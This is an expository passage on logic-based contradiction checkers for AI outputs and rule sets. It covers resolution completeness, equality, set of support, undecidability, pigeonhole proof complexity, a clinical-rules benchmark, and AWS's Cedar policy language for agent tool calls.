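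With factoring, the program derives S(b, b) and not-S(b, b) and then the empty clause. Without it, the program can cancel a literal of one clause against a literal of the other in four ways. Each leaves a literal joined to its own negation, such as "S(b, b) or not-S(b, b)". Such a clause is a *tautology*, meaning it is true in every situation. Tautologies look useless, and provers commonly delete them.

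If the program keeps this one, it can cancel not-S(b, b) against S(b, x) in the first clause, which leaves "S(b, b) or S(b, b)". If it also merges identical literals, it now has S(b, b), and two more steps produce the empty clause. If it doesn't merge them, every clause has two literals and the search fails as it did for the log. Without factoring, the result is therefore:

| | Program keeps tautologies | Program deletes tautologies |
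|---|---|---|
| **Merges identical literals** | Contradiction found | Miss |
| **Keeps repeated literals** | Miss | Miss |

Deleting tautologies is safe in a prover that has both resolution and factoring. A checker without factoring may miss contradictions that it would otherwise find if it deletes tautologies.

A checker does not need factoring for clauses without variables, as long as the program merges identical literals. It also does not need factoring for *Horn clauses*, which have at most one positive literal (a literal without a "not"). Course notes from the University of Miami credit Henschen and Wos with the 1974 result that resolving one pair of literals at a time is refutation-complete for Horn clauses. Many ordinary rules have this form. For example, "If A and B, then C" becomes "not-A or not-B or C", which has one positive literal. "P(x) or P(y)" is not a Horn clause because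 it has two positive literals.

### Why resolution with factoring is refutation-complete

Robinson's proof begins with clauses that contain no variables. Suppose a program applies resolution to them, merging identical literals, until it can derive nothing new. If it has not derived the empty clause, we can build a model of the clauses, which proves that they are consistent.

We go through the basic statements one at a time, in any order, and make each one true unless this would leave some clause with all its literals false. In that case, we make it false.

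This fails only if making the statement false also leaves some clause with all its literals false. Let r be the first such statement. Then one clause contains not-r, another contains r, and all the other literals in both are already false. Resolving the two clauses on r gives a clause made up of those false literals. The program has derived this clause, since it has derived everything it can, and it isn't the empty clause. So all the clause's literals were false before r's turn, which contradicts the choice of r as the first such statement. Every clause therefore ends up with at least one true literal.

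The proof depends on merging duplicate literals. If one of the clauses were "r or r" and the program cancelled only one copy of r, the new clause would still contain r, and the proof would fail.

The proof for clauses with variables uses a theorem of the logician Jacques Herbrand. If a finite set of clauses is contradictory, then so is some finite set of its *instances*, which are copies with particular terms in place of the variables. By the argument above, resolution can derive the empty clause from these instances. The rest of the proof shows that every step with the instances has a corresponding step with the original clauses. Logicians call this *lifting*.

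Factoring is necessary for lifting. If the only request is a, then "P(x) or P(y)" has the instance "P(a) or P(a)", which is just P(a). The proof with the instances ends by cancelling P(a) against not-P(a). With the original clauses, the program must first reduce "P(x) or P(y)" to a single literal, which only factoring can do.

The theorem guarantees that a proof exists. To be sure of finding it, the program also must not postpone any step forever.

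### Unit resolution

A *unit clause* has only one literal. *Unit resolution* combines two clauses only if at least one is a unit clause. The new clause is one literal shorter than the other clause, or shorter still if literals merge. Ordinary resolution can combine two clauses of five literals into one of eight, and longer clauses take more time to process.

Suppose an operator describes an agent's log in four sentences. Let p now mean "the agent logs the request" and q mean "the request contains personal data".

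- If a request contains no personal data, the agent logs it: p or q.
- If a request contains personal data, the agent logs it: p or not-q.
- The agent logs only requests that contain personal data: not-p or q.
- The agent logs no request that contains personal data: not-p or not-q.

The clauses "p or q", "p or not-q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q" are contradictory together, because each rules out one of the four combinations of truth values for p and q. Unit resolution can't take a step, because it needs a unit clause, one with a single literal, and there is none here. Ordinary resolution cancels q between the first two clauses and merges the two remaining copies of p to derive p. It derives not-p from the last two clauses in the same way, then derives the empty clause from p and not-p.

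People would probably find this contradiction by considering two cases, one where the request contains personal data and one where it does not, but unit resolution cannot reason by cases.

Unit resolution misses no contradictions among Horn clauses, which have at most one positive literal each. If it can derive nothing new from Horn clauses without variables and has not derived the empty clause, then the clauses can all be true together. They are all true when the true basic statements are exactly those that stand alone as clauses. Any clause that negates a false statement is true. In every other clause, each negated statement stands alone as a clause, so unit resolution has cancelled it. This leaves either the positive literal alone, which makes the clause true, or the empty clause, which has not been derived. The result extends to clauses with variables through their instances.

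The choice of vocabulary can make a rule look harder to check than it is. "Every request is approved or blocked" becomes "Approved(x) or Blocked(x)", which is not a Horn clause. If the translator had used "allowed" to mean "not blocked", the rule would be "Approved(x) or not Allowed(x)", which is a Horn clause. Unit resolution treats a literal and its negation alike, so it also misses no contradictions in a set that can be made Horn by replacing some of the basic statements with their opposites throughout. The four sentences about the log can't be made Horn this way, because they contain every combination of p, q and their negations, so one clause will always have two positive literals.

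SMT solvers make up for this weakness by guessing. *On First-Order Model-Based Reasoning* (Bonacina, Furbach and Sofronie-Stokkermans, 2015) describes how the solver tries to build a model and repairs it when a clause becomes false. In the example, it might guess that p is true. The third sentence then requires q and the fourth not-q. The solver uses resolution to trace the conflict back to the guess and adds the clause not-p. Now the first sentence requires q and the second not-q, and there is no guess left to change, so the set is contradictory.

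A developer can also keep ordinary resolution but take unit steps first, an idea Bonacina also attributes to Wos. The search stays complete as long as the prover eventually takes every other step. Provers also use a related rule, *unit-resulting resolution*, which uses unit clauses to cancel all but one literal of a clause at once. Adding this rule to ordinary resolution often speeds up the search, but a prover that used only this rule and unit resolution would still be incomplete.

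### Equality

The statements "the file's owner is Dana", "the owner has approved the deletion" and "Dana has not approved the deletion" can be written as the clauses a = b, P(a) and not-P(b), where a is the owner, b is Dana and P means "has approved the deletion".

Plain resolution treats "=" as a symbol with no special meaning, so it misses the contradiction among a = b, P(a) and not-P(b), which most people would see at once. It can't cancel P(a) against not-P(b), because a and b are different names and neither is a variable it can substitute for. No other pair cancels either, so it can't take a single step.

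One solution is to define equality with axioms stating that everything equals itself, that the two sides of an equation can be swapped, and that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Each symbol for a property, relation or function also needs an axiom that lets equals replace equals. For P, this is "not x = y, or not-P(x), or P(y)". Resolving it with a = b gives "not-P(a) or P(b)", and resolving that with P(a) gives P(b), which contradicts not-P(b).

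A vocabulary with 200 such symbols needs 200 replacement axioms. The larger problem is that the axioms are general enough to combine with almost everything. Bonacina writes that they make resolution far too slow in most cases.

George Robinson (not the Robinson who introduced resolution) and Wos therefore proposed *paramodulation*, a rule that replaces a term by an equal term inside a clause. From a = b and P(a), it derives P(b) directly. The original rule could also replace variables, which match any term, so it still produced a great many clauses. The first proof of completeness needed the replacement of variables and some extra axioms. Robinson and Wos conjectured that neither was necessary, and researchers took decades to settle the matter and to combine the rule safely with ways of simplifying clauses.

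A completeness theorem may not cover equality. Gallier's textbook chapter *Resolution In First-Order Logic* leaves equality out because the completeness proof for paramodulation is "rather delicate". Readers who are told that a product uses a complete method should therefore check whether the theorem applies to formulas with equations.

Some programs use only *demodulation*, which simplifies clauses by replacing terms with simpler equal ones, but only when the equation is a clause by itself. Suppose that the owner is either Dana or Lee, the owner has approved, and neither Dana nor Lee has approved. The only equations are in "owner = Dana or owner = Lee", so demodulation can't use them, and resolution has nothing to cancel. These programs therefore miss the contradiction. Paramodulation can replace "owner" in the second statement to derive "Dana has approved or owner = Lee". Since Dana hasn't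 approved, the owner is Lee, so Lee has approved, which contradicts the last statement.

A checker doesn't need equality rules if the formulas contain no equations, but the equations may be missing only because the translator left them out. An agent's logs might refer to one person by name, by account number and as "the requester", and someone has to record that all three are the same person.

People also assume that different names refer to different people, but this assumption is not built into first-order logic. If only one person may hold a key and both Dana and Lee hold it, a checker with full equality rules concludes that Dana is Lee. The checker has all the inference rules it needs, but it reports a contradiction only after someone adds the background fact that Dana and Lee are two people.

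### Arithmetic

Replacing numeric conditions with labels causes similar misses. If "the visitor is over 65" and "the visitor is under 18" become Over65(v) and Under18(v), plain resolution misses the contradiction because neither label is the negation of the other.

For a few labels, the translator can write down the missing connections, such as "not Over65(x) or not Under18(x)". But the number of clauses grows quickly, and twenty mutually exclusive age bands need 190, one for each pair. A list of excluded pairs is also not enough when a conflict comes from a sum. Suppose an agent may spend at most $35 in total and must spend at least $20 on storage and at least $20 on backups. Any two of these three rules are consistent, but the three together are contradictory.

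An SMT solver has separate procedures for arithmetic. Given "age > 65" and "age < 18", its main search treats the two comparisons as basic statements and may set both to true. The arithmetic procedure then finds that no number satisfies both and supplies a clause requiring at least one of them to be false. With this clause, the main search can find the contradiction. Bonacina and colleagues call such a clause a lemma of the theory, in this case arithmetic.

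The solver can do this only if the translator has written ages as numbers. Bonacina and colleagues also note that SMT solvers typically work on clauses without variables. A general rule such as "every visitor over 65 gets a discount" may then have to be written out for each visitor.

A checker doesn't need arithmetic if no contradiction depends on comparing or adding numbers. For example, it can treat "form 12" and "form 13" as plain names if no rule depends on which number is larger.

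### Set of support

A company that checks an AI model's output against a fixed set of rules may not want to search through the rules again for every output. The *set-of-support* strategy avoids this by putting some clauses, here the new output, into a support set. Every resolution step must use at least one clause from that set, and each newly derived clause joins it, so the program never combines two of the old rules with each other.

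Wos developed this strategy for mathematics. If the axioms of a theory are consistent, no contradiction can come from the axioms alone, so there is no point in combining them with one another. The strategy is refutation-complete if the clauses outside the support set are consistent, but a company's rules may be inconsistent.

Suppose that the rules for an agent's logs contain these four statements:

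- The agent keeps its logs for a year.
- If it keeps them for a year, they will still exist in six months.
- The agent deletes its logs after 30 days.
- If it deletes them after 30 days, they will not exist in six months.

If the rules are contradictory and an AI model outputs "The meeting is on Tuesday," which no rule negates, a checker that starts only from the output has nothing to resolve that sentence with and raises no alarm. Resolution without this restriction would find the contradiction among the rules in a few steps.

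The checker's silence is a problem even if nothing is wrong with the sentence about the meeting, because the contradiction in the rules also affects outputs about the logs. If the AI model outputs "The logs will exist in six months", the checker finds a conflict with the last two rules. If it outputs the opposite, the checker finds a conflict with the first two. It raises an alarm either way, and the people who investigate may blame the AI model when the fault is in the rules.

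Haifani, Tourret and Weidenbach prove in *Generalized Completeness for SOS Resolution and its Application to a New Notion of Relevance* that the strategy can find a contradiction if and only if at least one clause in the support set occurs in some resolution proof of a contradiction from all the clauses together. Both sentences about the logs occur in such a proof, and the one about the meeting does not. If the old rules are consistent, every such proof has to use the output, so the original condition is enough.

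The company can fix this by checking the rules by themselves with a complete method, and repeating the check whenever someone changes them. The restricted search can then check the individual outputs. If the check of the rules ends undecided, the company doesn't know whether the strategy is complete for those rules.

The strategy can also fail because the program stores a clause in the wrong place. Bonacina and colleagues give an example with the rules not-P and "P or Q" and the new statement not-Q. Suppose P means that the agent sends a file and Q means that it asks for approval. Under the rules, the agent does not send the file, and it either sends the file or asks. These rules are consistent, but the new statement that the agent does not ask contradicts them. Many provers use a unit clause such as not-Q to shorten other clauses, so the program replaces "P or Q" with P. If it leaves P among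 the rules, the strategy forbids combining P with not-P, because both are now rules. Not-Q has nothing left to cancel against, so the program misses the contradiction. The solution is to put P in the support set, because the program used the new statement to derive it.

A checker that combines two restrictions can miss a contradiction that either restriction alone would let it find. *Ordered resolution* ranks the basic statements and lets a program cancel only the highest-ranked literal of each clause. Used alone (with factoring), it is refutation-complete. Take the rules "p or q" and "not-p or q", rank p above q, and let the new statement be not-q. Ordered resolution derives q from the two rules and cancels it against not-q. The set-of-support strategy uses not-q to derive p from one rule and not-p from the other, and these cancel. A program that applies both restrictions can't combine the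 two rules with each other, because neither comes from the new statement, and it can't cancel q in either rule, because p ranks higher. It therefore misses the contradiction, although the rules are consistent. *How can we prove that a proof search method is not an instance of another?* (2023) states more generally that this combination needs a stronger condition than the consistency of the old clauses.

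### The occurs check

If a developer leaves out a condition that limits a rule, the program can draw more conclusions than before, and some of them may be false. The argument about dropping rules doesn't apply to such changes.

Suppose every agent reports to its supervisor and no agent reports to itself. If P(x, y) means that x reports to y and f(x) is the supervisor of x, the clauses are P(x, f(x)) and not-P(y, y). They are consistent because both hold if, for example, the only agents are two who supervise each other.

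Resolution can cancel these literals only if some substitution makes them match. The first positions match if y is x. The second positions then require x and f(x) to be the same expression, which is impossible because f(x) always contains one more f than x does. Robinson's procedure for finding substitutions therefore includes the *occurs check*, which tests whether a variable occurs inside the term that is to replace it. If it does, the procedure reports that the literals don't match.

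A program without the occurs check accepts f(x) as a substitute for x, cancels the two literals and derives the empty clause, so it falsely reports a contradiction in an ordinary reporting structure. Many implementations of the programming language Prolog skip the check by default to save time. This may be acceptable when the programmer knows that the problem can't come up, but a contradiction checker that skips the check is unsound.

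A checker can also miss contradictions if it doesn't rename variables before combining two clauses. The clauses need different variables because the x in one has nothing to do with the x in the other. For example, "every agent is monitored" and "no agent's supervisor is monitored" become M(x) and not-M(f(x)), where f(x) is x's supervisor. These clauses contradict each other. If the checker renames the first clause's x to y, it can substitute f(x) for y and cancel the literals. If it doesn't, the occurs check correctly prevents it from matching x with f(x), and it misses the contradiction.

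If a supplier simplifies a checker's inference rules, the checker is still sound as long as it accepts only steps that a sound checker would accept. If it accepts any additional steps, someone needs a new proof of soundness.

### Why engineers leave rules out

Researchers use incomplete methods mainly because a complete one may be too slow to be useful. According to Bonacina, they still commonly prove a method complete and then use incomplete strategies in their programs and experiments, because these can prove more theorems. Wos proposed two incomplete refinements of set of support. One discards clauses with more than a fixed number of literals, and the other discards clauses that take more than a fixed number of levels of inference to derive.

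The University of Miami notes describe resolution as "theoretically refutation complete, practically incomplete". A complete checker that runs out of time may miss more contradictions than an incomplete one that searches quickly. The incomplete checker could easily be the better choice for a product that only points out mistakes to a person.

Provers can also save time by deleting redundant clauses, and if they do this correctly they lose no contradictions. One way to do this is subsumption, which Bonacina reports that Wos considered an even more important contribution by Robinson than resolution. Resolution and factoring remain refutation-complete with subsumption if the program tests each new clause against the old ones before it uses the new clause to delete any of them. Otherwise, it could keep replacing clauses with equivalent ones forever and never reach the contradiction.

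A developer can also try unit resolution first, since it is fast and may find a contradiction almost immediately. Because unit resolution is sound, the program doesn't need to repeat a successful search with more rules. If it finds no contradiction, the program can check whether the input belongs to a class on which unit resolution is complete. This check is easy for Horn clauses without equations, because the program only has to count positive literals and look for equality signs. If the input is outside that class, the program can add the missing rules and continue, or report "undecided" if it has none to add.

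## Time limits, undecidable logics and the choice of a simpler language

A checker that has every rule from the previous section can still miss contradictions. In first-order logic, no program can give the right answer within a finite time on every input. In propositional logic, which has no variables, a program always can, but it may take too long. Many developers therefore write their rules in a simpler language that allows a complete and usually quick check. Formulas in that language can't express some of the original text's meaning.

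### Why no program can decide every case

With unlimited time, a refutation-complete program finds every contradiction, but it may run forever on a consistent set, such as Robinson's clauses about zero and its successors. While it is still running, nobody can tell whether it will ever find a contradiction.

Take a procedure that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Let Reached(x) mean that the procedure reaches x:

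- Reached(26).
- If Reached(x) and x is even, then Reached(x/2).
- If Reached(x) and x is odd, then Reached(3x + 1).
- not Reached(1).

A program that works through the numbers one at a time derives 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and so finds a contradiction with the last statement after ten steps. Starting from 27 instead of 26, it needs 111 steps. Nobody has found a starting number that never reaches 1, or proved that none exists. If some number's sequence grew forever, the statements about it would be consistent and the program would never stop.

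In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can avoid this problem altogether. To follow Turing's argument, suppose that a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text. If that program would stop, D runs forever. Otherwise, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

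A program that could decide whether any given set of first-order statements is contradictory could also decide whether any given program stops. We can describe a program in clauses, with one for its starting state and others for how each instruction changes the state, and then add the claim that the program never stops. If it does stop, a checker can derive each state up to the last one and contradict the claim. If it never stops, its endless run is a model of the whole set, so the set is consistent. The set is therefore contradictory exactly when the program stops, and no program can decide that in every case.

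### What a time limit does to a complete method

A time limit makes a complete method incomplete. With a limit of 50 steps, the program above finds the contradiction for 26 but misses the one for 27.

No formula can calculate, from the text of the clauses, a time limit long enough for the checker to find every contradiction. If one could, the checker could run until that limit, and finding no contradiction by then would prove the clauses consistent. The checker would then decide every case, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A company that doubles the limit will catch some more contradictions, but no limit it can calculate will catch all of them.

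A time limit also makes the misses unpredictable. They depend on the hardware, the order of the clauses and what else the server is doing, so the same rules may produce an alarm on one run but not the next. A limit on the number of inference steps is easier to audit because the result is repeatable, as long as the program's other settings stay the same.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The pigeonhole principle is the standard example of how long a search can take in propositional logic. If eleven pigeons sit in ten holes, at least two share a hole. The same problem comes up when eleven AI agents each need their own sandbox and there are only ten.

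Let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, there are 110 such statements. The clauses say that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one:

- p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, 10), for each pigeon i. This gives 11 clauses.
- not-p(i, j) or not-p(k, j), for each hole j and each pair of different pigeons i and k. There are 55 pairs and 10 holes, so this gives 550 clauses.

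These 561 clauses are contradictory. Trying every combination of truth values would mean checking 2^110 cases, or about 10^33. Resolution can do much better. One refutation first derives, for each single hole, that at least one of the first two pigeons is in another hole. Then it derives, for each pair of holes, that at least one of the first three pigeons is outside the pair. It continues in this way until it considers all ten holes together, where "at least one pigeon is in another hole" is the empty clause. The refutation goes through 1,023 sets of holes and takes 33,280 resolution steps, which is easy for a computer. But the number of steps slightly more than doubles with each extra hole:

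| Pigeons | Holes | Basic statements | Clauses | Steps in this refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 561 | 33,280 |
| 21 | 20 | 420 | 4,221 | about 121 million |
| 51 | 50 | 2,550 | 63,801 | about 7 × 10^17 |

A cleverer refutation might be shorter, but its size would still grow exponentially with the number of holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for some positive constant c and all large enough n, every resolution refutation for n holes and n + 1 pigeons has a size of at least 2^(cn). *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) restates this result. The theorem concerns growth, so it doesn't give a minimum size for ten holes.

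Adding pigeons makes the contradiction more obvious to people but doesn't make the refutations short. Raz reports in *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* that with n holes and any number of pigeons, their length still grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the cube root of n.

### How new definitions shorten the proof

People see the contradiction by counting, but a clause can't directly express a number of pigeons. The *extension rule* lets the program introduce a new symbol as an abbreviation. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 to give short proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

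The program removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. It takes pigeon 11 out of its hole and, if another pigeon is in hole 10, moves that pigeon to the freed hole. Let q(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j after the move. For the first ten pigeons and the first nine holes, the program defines q(i, j) as "p(i, j), or both p(i, 10) and p(11, j)". From the old clauses and these definitions, it derives that each of the ten pigeons is in one of the nine holes and that no two share one. This is the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, so the program repeats the step until two pigeons are left for one hole, a contradiction it can find at once. For eleven pigeons, it needs 330 new symbols in total, and the length of the proof grows only as a fixed power of the number of holes.

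The checker stays sound even though the definitions don't follow from the old clauses, because any model of the old clauses becomes a model of the larger set once each new symbol gets the value its definition requires. The defined symbols must not already appear in the rules, because redefining an existing symbol could cause a false alarm.

The extension rule makes the proof shorter, but it can make the search harder because the program can choose from unlimited definitions, most of them useless. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) notes that all previously known short proofs of the pigeonhole principle used extension or one of two other powerful rules, cut and substitution.

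A translator can also avoid the problem by writing the rules as sums. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, each pigeon's row of statements adds up to at least 1 and each hole's column to at most 1. The same statements then total at least 11 when added by row and at most 10 when added by column. An arithmetic solver can find this contradiction quickly from the 21 inequalities.

Not every extra kind of reasoning helps. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle in resolution*, Braun (2026) studies a stronger version of resolution that can also handle statements such as "an odd number of these are true". According to this preprint, which Braun wrote with substantial help from AI models, refutations in this stronger system still grow almost exponentially on a version of the pigeonhole principle that writes hole numbers in binary. The stated bound starts at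 2^32 holes, more than four billion, so it does not directly apply to rule sets of ordinary size.

### What a fast and complete method would imply

Whether some other method could find every propositional contradiction quickly depends on open problems about three classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

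The question of whether a set of clauses can all be true together is in NP, because a model proves that the answer is yes, and a program can check the model clause by clause. Cook showed in 1971 that if a program could answer this question in polynomial time, every question in NP could be answered in polynomial time.

Suppose a sound checker raised an alarm on every contradictory set of propositional clauses within polynomial time. If it raised no alarm in that time, the clauses would be consistent. The checker would therefore solve Cook's satisfiability problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Both would also equal coNP, because reversing the answers of a program that solves a problem also solves the opposite problem.

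Short proofs would imply less than a fast search would. If some sound system, whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time, had a polynomial-length refutation of every contradictory set, then NP would equal coNP. P might still be smaller than NP, since a short proof can be hard to find. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that the converse also holds, so such a system exists if and only if NP equals coNP. Haken's theorem rules out only resolution as that system.

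Most computer scientists believe P, NP and coNP are three different classes, though nobody has proved it. A supplier who claims that a checker for propositional logic is sound, complete and fast on every input is therefore claiming to have solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

These limits concern the hardest inputs, and ordinary ones are often easy. Sudoku on boards of any size is as hard as any problem in NP, yet *Position* cites a solver that needs about 2.7 microseconds for a typical puzzle and 42 microseconds for the hardest. A buyer can learn more from running a checker on real rule sets than from worst-case theory.

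### Languages simple enough for a complete check

If a developer restricts the language, a program can always decide whether the formulas are contradictory. Each restriction leaves something out.

Propositional rules can't express "every", so a rule about all files becomes a separate formula for each file. If a contradiction involves a file nobody listed, the checker misses it.

A checker can test *Horn clauses* without variables in time proportional to their length. These clauses can't express some choices, such as "each incident goes to exactly one of three teams", even if the translator replaces some statements with their opposites. They can state that no two teams receive the same incident, but stating that at least one team receives it takes a clause with three positive literals. If the translator drops that clause, a log in which no team received incident 12 is consistent with the remaining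 rules, and the checker raises no alarm. Horn clauses with variables, which include the statements about 26 and clauses that describe how a program runs, are not always decidable either. To guarantee a verdict, the developer also has to ban functions, such as "the successor of x", which can produce new terms without end.

*Linear arithmetic* allows adding, comparing and multiplying by a fixed number, but not multiplying two unknown numbers. Suppose every order must have at least 30 units, each unit costs at least $40 and no order may exceed $1,000. No order can satisfy these rules, because 30 units at $40 each cost $1,200. If the translator makes the total a separate unknown because the language doesn't allow multiplying quantity by price, a solver can set the total to $900 and find a model, missing the contradiction. Allowing products of unknown whole numbers would make the problem undecidable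 again.

*Finite domains* give each variable a fixed list of values, such as ten agents or the whole numbers from 0 to 100, so a program can try every case. The rules "each agent has its own sandbox" and "there are ten sandboxes" are consistent for ten agents, so a checker with a list of ten misses the contradiction that an eleventh agent would create. Lists that are too short can also cause false alarms. For example, "After every logged event, the agent logs a later one" has no model with only 100 events. The checker needs a specific limit on the number of agents, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide in every case whether a set of first-order statements has a finite model.

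In each of these languages, the checker can be complete for the formulas and still miss contradictions in the text. *Position* gives a similar example with a program that solves Sudoku puzzles from images. A neural network reads the digits and a solver fills the grid. The solver follows the rules of Sudoku, so the errors come from misread digits.

Choosing a simpler language can be a good trade, because a person can review the rules that don't fit in it, but not a proof the checker never found. This depends on the translator reporting those rules instead of silently simplifying them.

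### A test on clinical rules

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) measures how well this works for rules that might guide an AI system in medical care. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for Waymark, which provides free services to Medicaid patients. A language model wrote the code and the first draft of the text under their direction.

The researchers built CIV-Bench, a benchmark of 832 artificial rule sets and state machines. A state machine describes how a patient's record changes from one visit to the next. Each item comes with a safety property, for example that the rules never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together, or that a patient's need for housing stays on record until someone has dealt with it. Of the items, 612 violate their property and the other 220 satisfy it.

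Z3 works by refutation, checking the rules together with the negation of the safety property. A contradiction means that the property follows from the rules, while a model is an input that violates the property. For state machines, the program looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps and then tries to prove by induction that none can occur later.

A physician among the researchers wrote the safety properties. A separate program, which didn't use a solver, checked which items violated them. It tried every possible input of each rule set and explored the states that each machine can reach, up to a limit chosen to cover them all. The researchers also ran each item that violated a property on a concrete case to confirm the violation.

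They compared Z3 with 1,000 random tests per item and with two language models that judged the rules directly:

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 30.2 |
| Random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 |

Random testing found every violation that needed at most four conditions or visits to coincide, but only 36% of those that needed twelve. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items and, by majority vote, found 16 of 20 violations and raised one false alarm.

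Z3's perfect score on CIV-Bench is mainly evidence that the researchers encoded the rules correctly. All the variables are yes-or-no values, short ordered lists or whole numbers within fixed limits, so a complete check is possible, and the rule sets are small enough for it to take milliseconds. Before running the comparison, the researchers predicted that Z3 would find more violations than the other methods, but GPT-5.5 found just as many. Unlike GPT-5.5, Z3 also provides a proof that covers every input.

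Even that proof depends on how the program handles time limits. The researchers found that their verifier was reporting some timeouts as "holds", meaning that the rules were safe, and they fixed it to report timeouts as undecided. Buyers of such a checker should test for this mistake by setting a very short time limit and checking the verdict.

The researchers also encoded parts of three published medical guidelines. For feverish infants between 8 and 60 days old, Z3 proved for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results that the rules never discharge a baby who should stay. When the researchers left one blood test out of the rules, Z3 found that a 22-day-old with an abnormal result would be discharged. In a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy, Z3 caught an "and" that should have been an "or". Z3 could catch these errors because the safety property it checked the rules against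 was correct. If the same mistake had been in both the rules and the property, Z3 would have proved the faulty rules safe.

The study didn't test a system in use. Real clinical rules are larger and involve doses, time intervals and many exceptions. The researchers expect solvers could still decide rules with such quantities, though with more computation, but they say the method doesn't cover free text.

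### Cedar, a policy language built for analysis

Developers can also design the language around the check. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what in an application. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

Cedar has no general loops and can multiply a number only by a constant. Teams that belong to other teams posed another difficulty. Suppose that a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. This condition can never be true, because no team in Cedar can belong to itself, even indirectly. But a solver without this rule finds a model that satisfies the condition and misses the contradiction. Adding the rule for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable.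 Cutler and colleagues instead add it only for the teams that the policy can look up, here A and B. This is enough because a policy can look up only finitely many teams.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs in Lean that five analyses of Cedar policies are sound and complete, assuming that the underlying solver has no errors. A demonstration tool analysed the policies of eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three. The solver took a median of less than 40 milliseconds to answer a query. Torlak reports that Zelkova, an earlier AWS tool, is sound but not complete, and that AWS runs it a billion times a day.

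The analyses can find problems that are not contradictions. In Cedar, the company's instructions "Do not delete files" and "You may delete temporary files" would become a "forbid" and a "permit". The "forbid" overrides the "permit", so there is no conflict, but the agent can't delete temporary files. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that reports when a "permit" has no effect. In its example, a developer rewrites the rules of a photo-sharing application, and the tool shows that owners can no longer see their private photos.

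AWS now also offers Cedar for AI agents. The company's *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against Cedar policies before the agent can make it. Customers can write the policies themselves or have the system generate them from ordinary language, which brings back the risk of mistranslation. *AutoCedar* (2026) deals with this risk by settling the requirements from reviewed documents before a language model writes the policy. A solver then compares the policy with those requirements over every possible request.

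Cedar works best for rules about single actions with clear conditions. It evaluates each policy against one request and the data the application supplies, so it can enforce "at most three refunds a day" only if the application keeps count. It can enforce a rule such as "do not mislead customers" only if another program first labels each message as misleading or not, and the solver cannot check those labels.

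## Confirming an alarm and testing whether silence means consistency

If a sound checker raises an alarm and the software works as designed, the formulas are contradictory. Before anyone blocks an output or rewrites a rule, someone should find out which statements conflict, check the proof, and compare the formulas with the original text. Silence needs a different test, because an incomplete checker misses some contradictions.

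### From an alarm to a small core

Suppose a checker raises an alarm on five statements about an AI agent. Let d stand for "the agent deleted the backup", a for "Dana approved" and e for "the backup contains customer data".

- A: The agent deleted the backup (d).
- B: If the agent deleted the backup, Dana approved (not-d or a).
- C: Dana did not approve (not-a).
- D: The agent did not delete the backup (not-d).
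- E: The backup contains customer data (e).

A simple way to find an unsatisfiable core is to leave out one statement at a time and run the checker again. If the rest is still contradictory, the statement stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in.

| Statement left out | Statements tested | Contradictory? | What happens to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | No | Goes back in |
| B | A, C, D, E | Yes | Stays out |
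| C | A, D, E | Yes | Stays out |
| D | A, E | No | Goes back in |
| E | A, D | Yes | Stays out |

This leaves A and D. The core is *minimal*, meaning that it becomes consistent if anyone removes either statement.

A set can have several minimal cores, and the order of the tests determines which one the program finds. If it starts with E and works backwards, it removes E and D and ends with A, B and C. An auditor who sees only the core of A and D might withdraw D and think the problem is solved, although A, B and C still contradict one another. So the checker has to run again after every repair.

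The procedure also works with an incomplete checker. If the checker misses a contradiction in one of the tests, the program puts back a statement it could have left out, so the core may be larger than necessary. The core is still contradictory, because the program leaves a statement out only after an alarm.

The procedure needs one test per statement, which can be slow for a large rule set. Starting with only the statements the proof used is faster. Each formula should have a label that links it to its sentence in the original text or marks it as a background fact the translator added.

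### Wrong verdicts from SMT solvers

The proof that resolution is sound covers only the inference rule, so a program that applies the rule can still have bugs. Testers have found many bugs in SMT solvers, which are complex programs.

In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) tested seven mature solvers with STORM, a program that automatically alters formulas and runs the solvers on them without looking at the solvers' code. STORM found 29 previously unknown critical bugs, which are errors that can lead to wrong verdicts.

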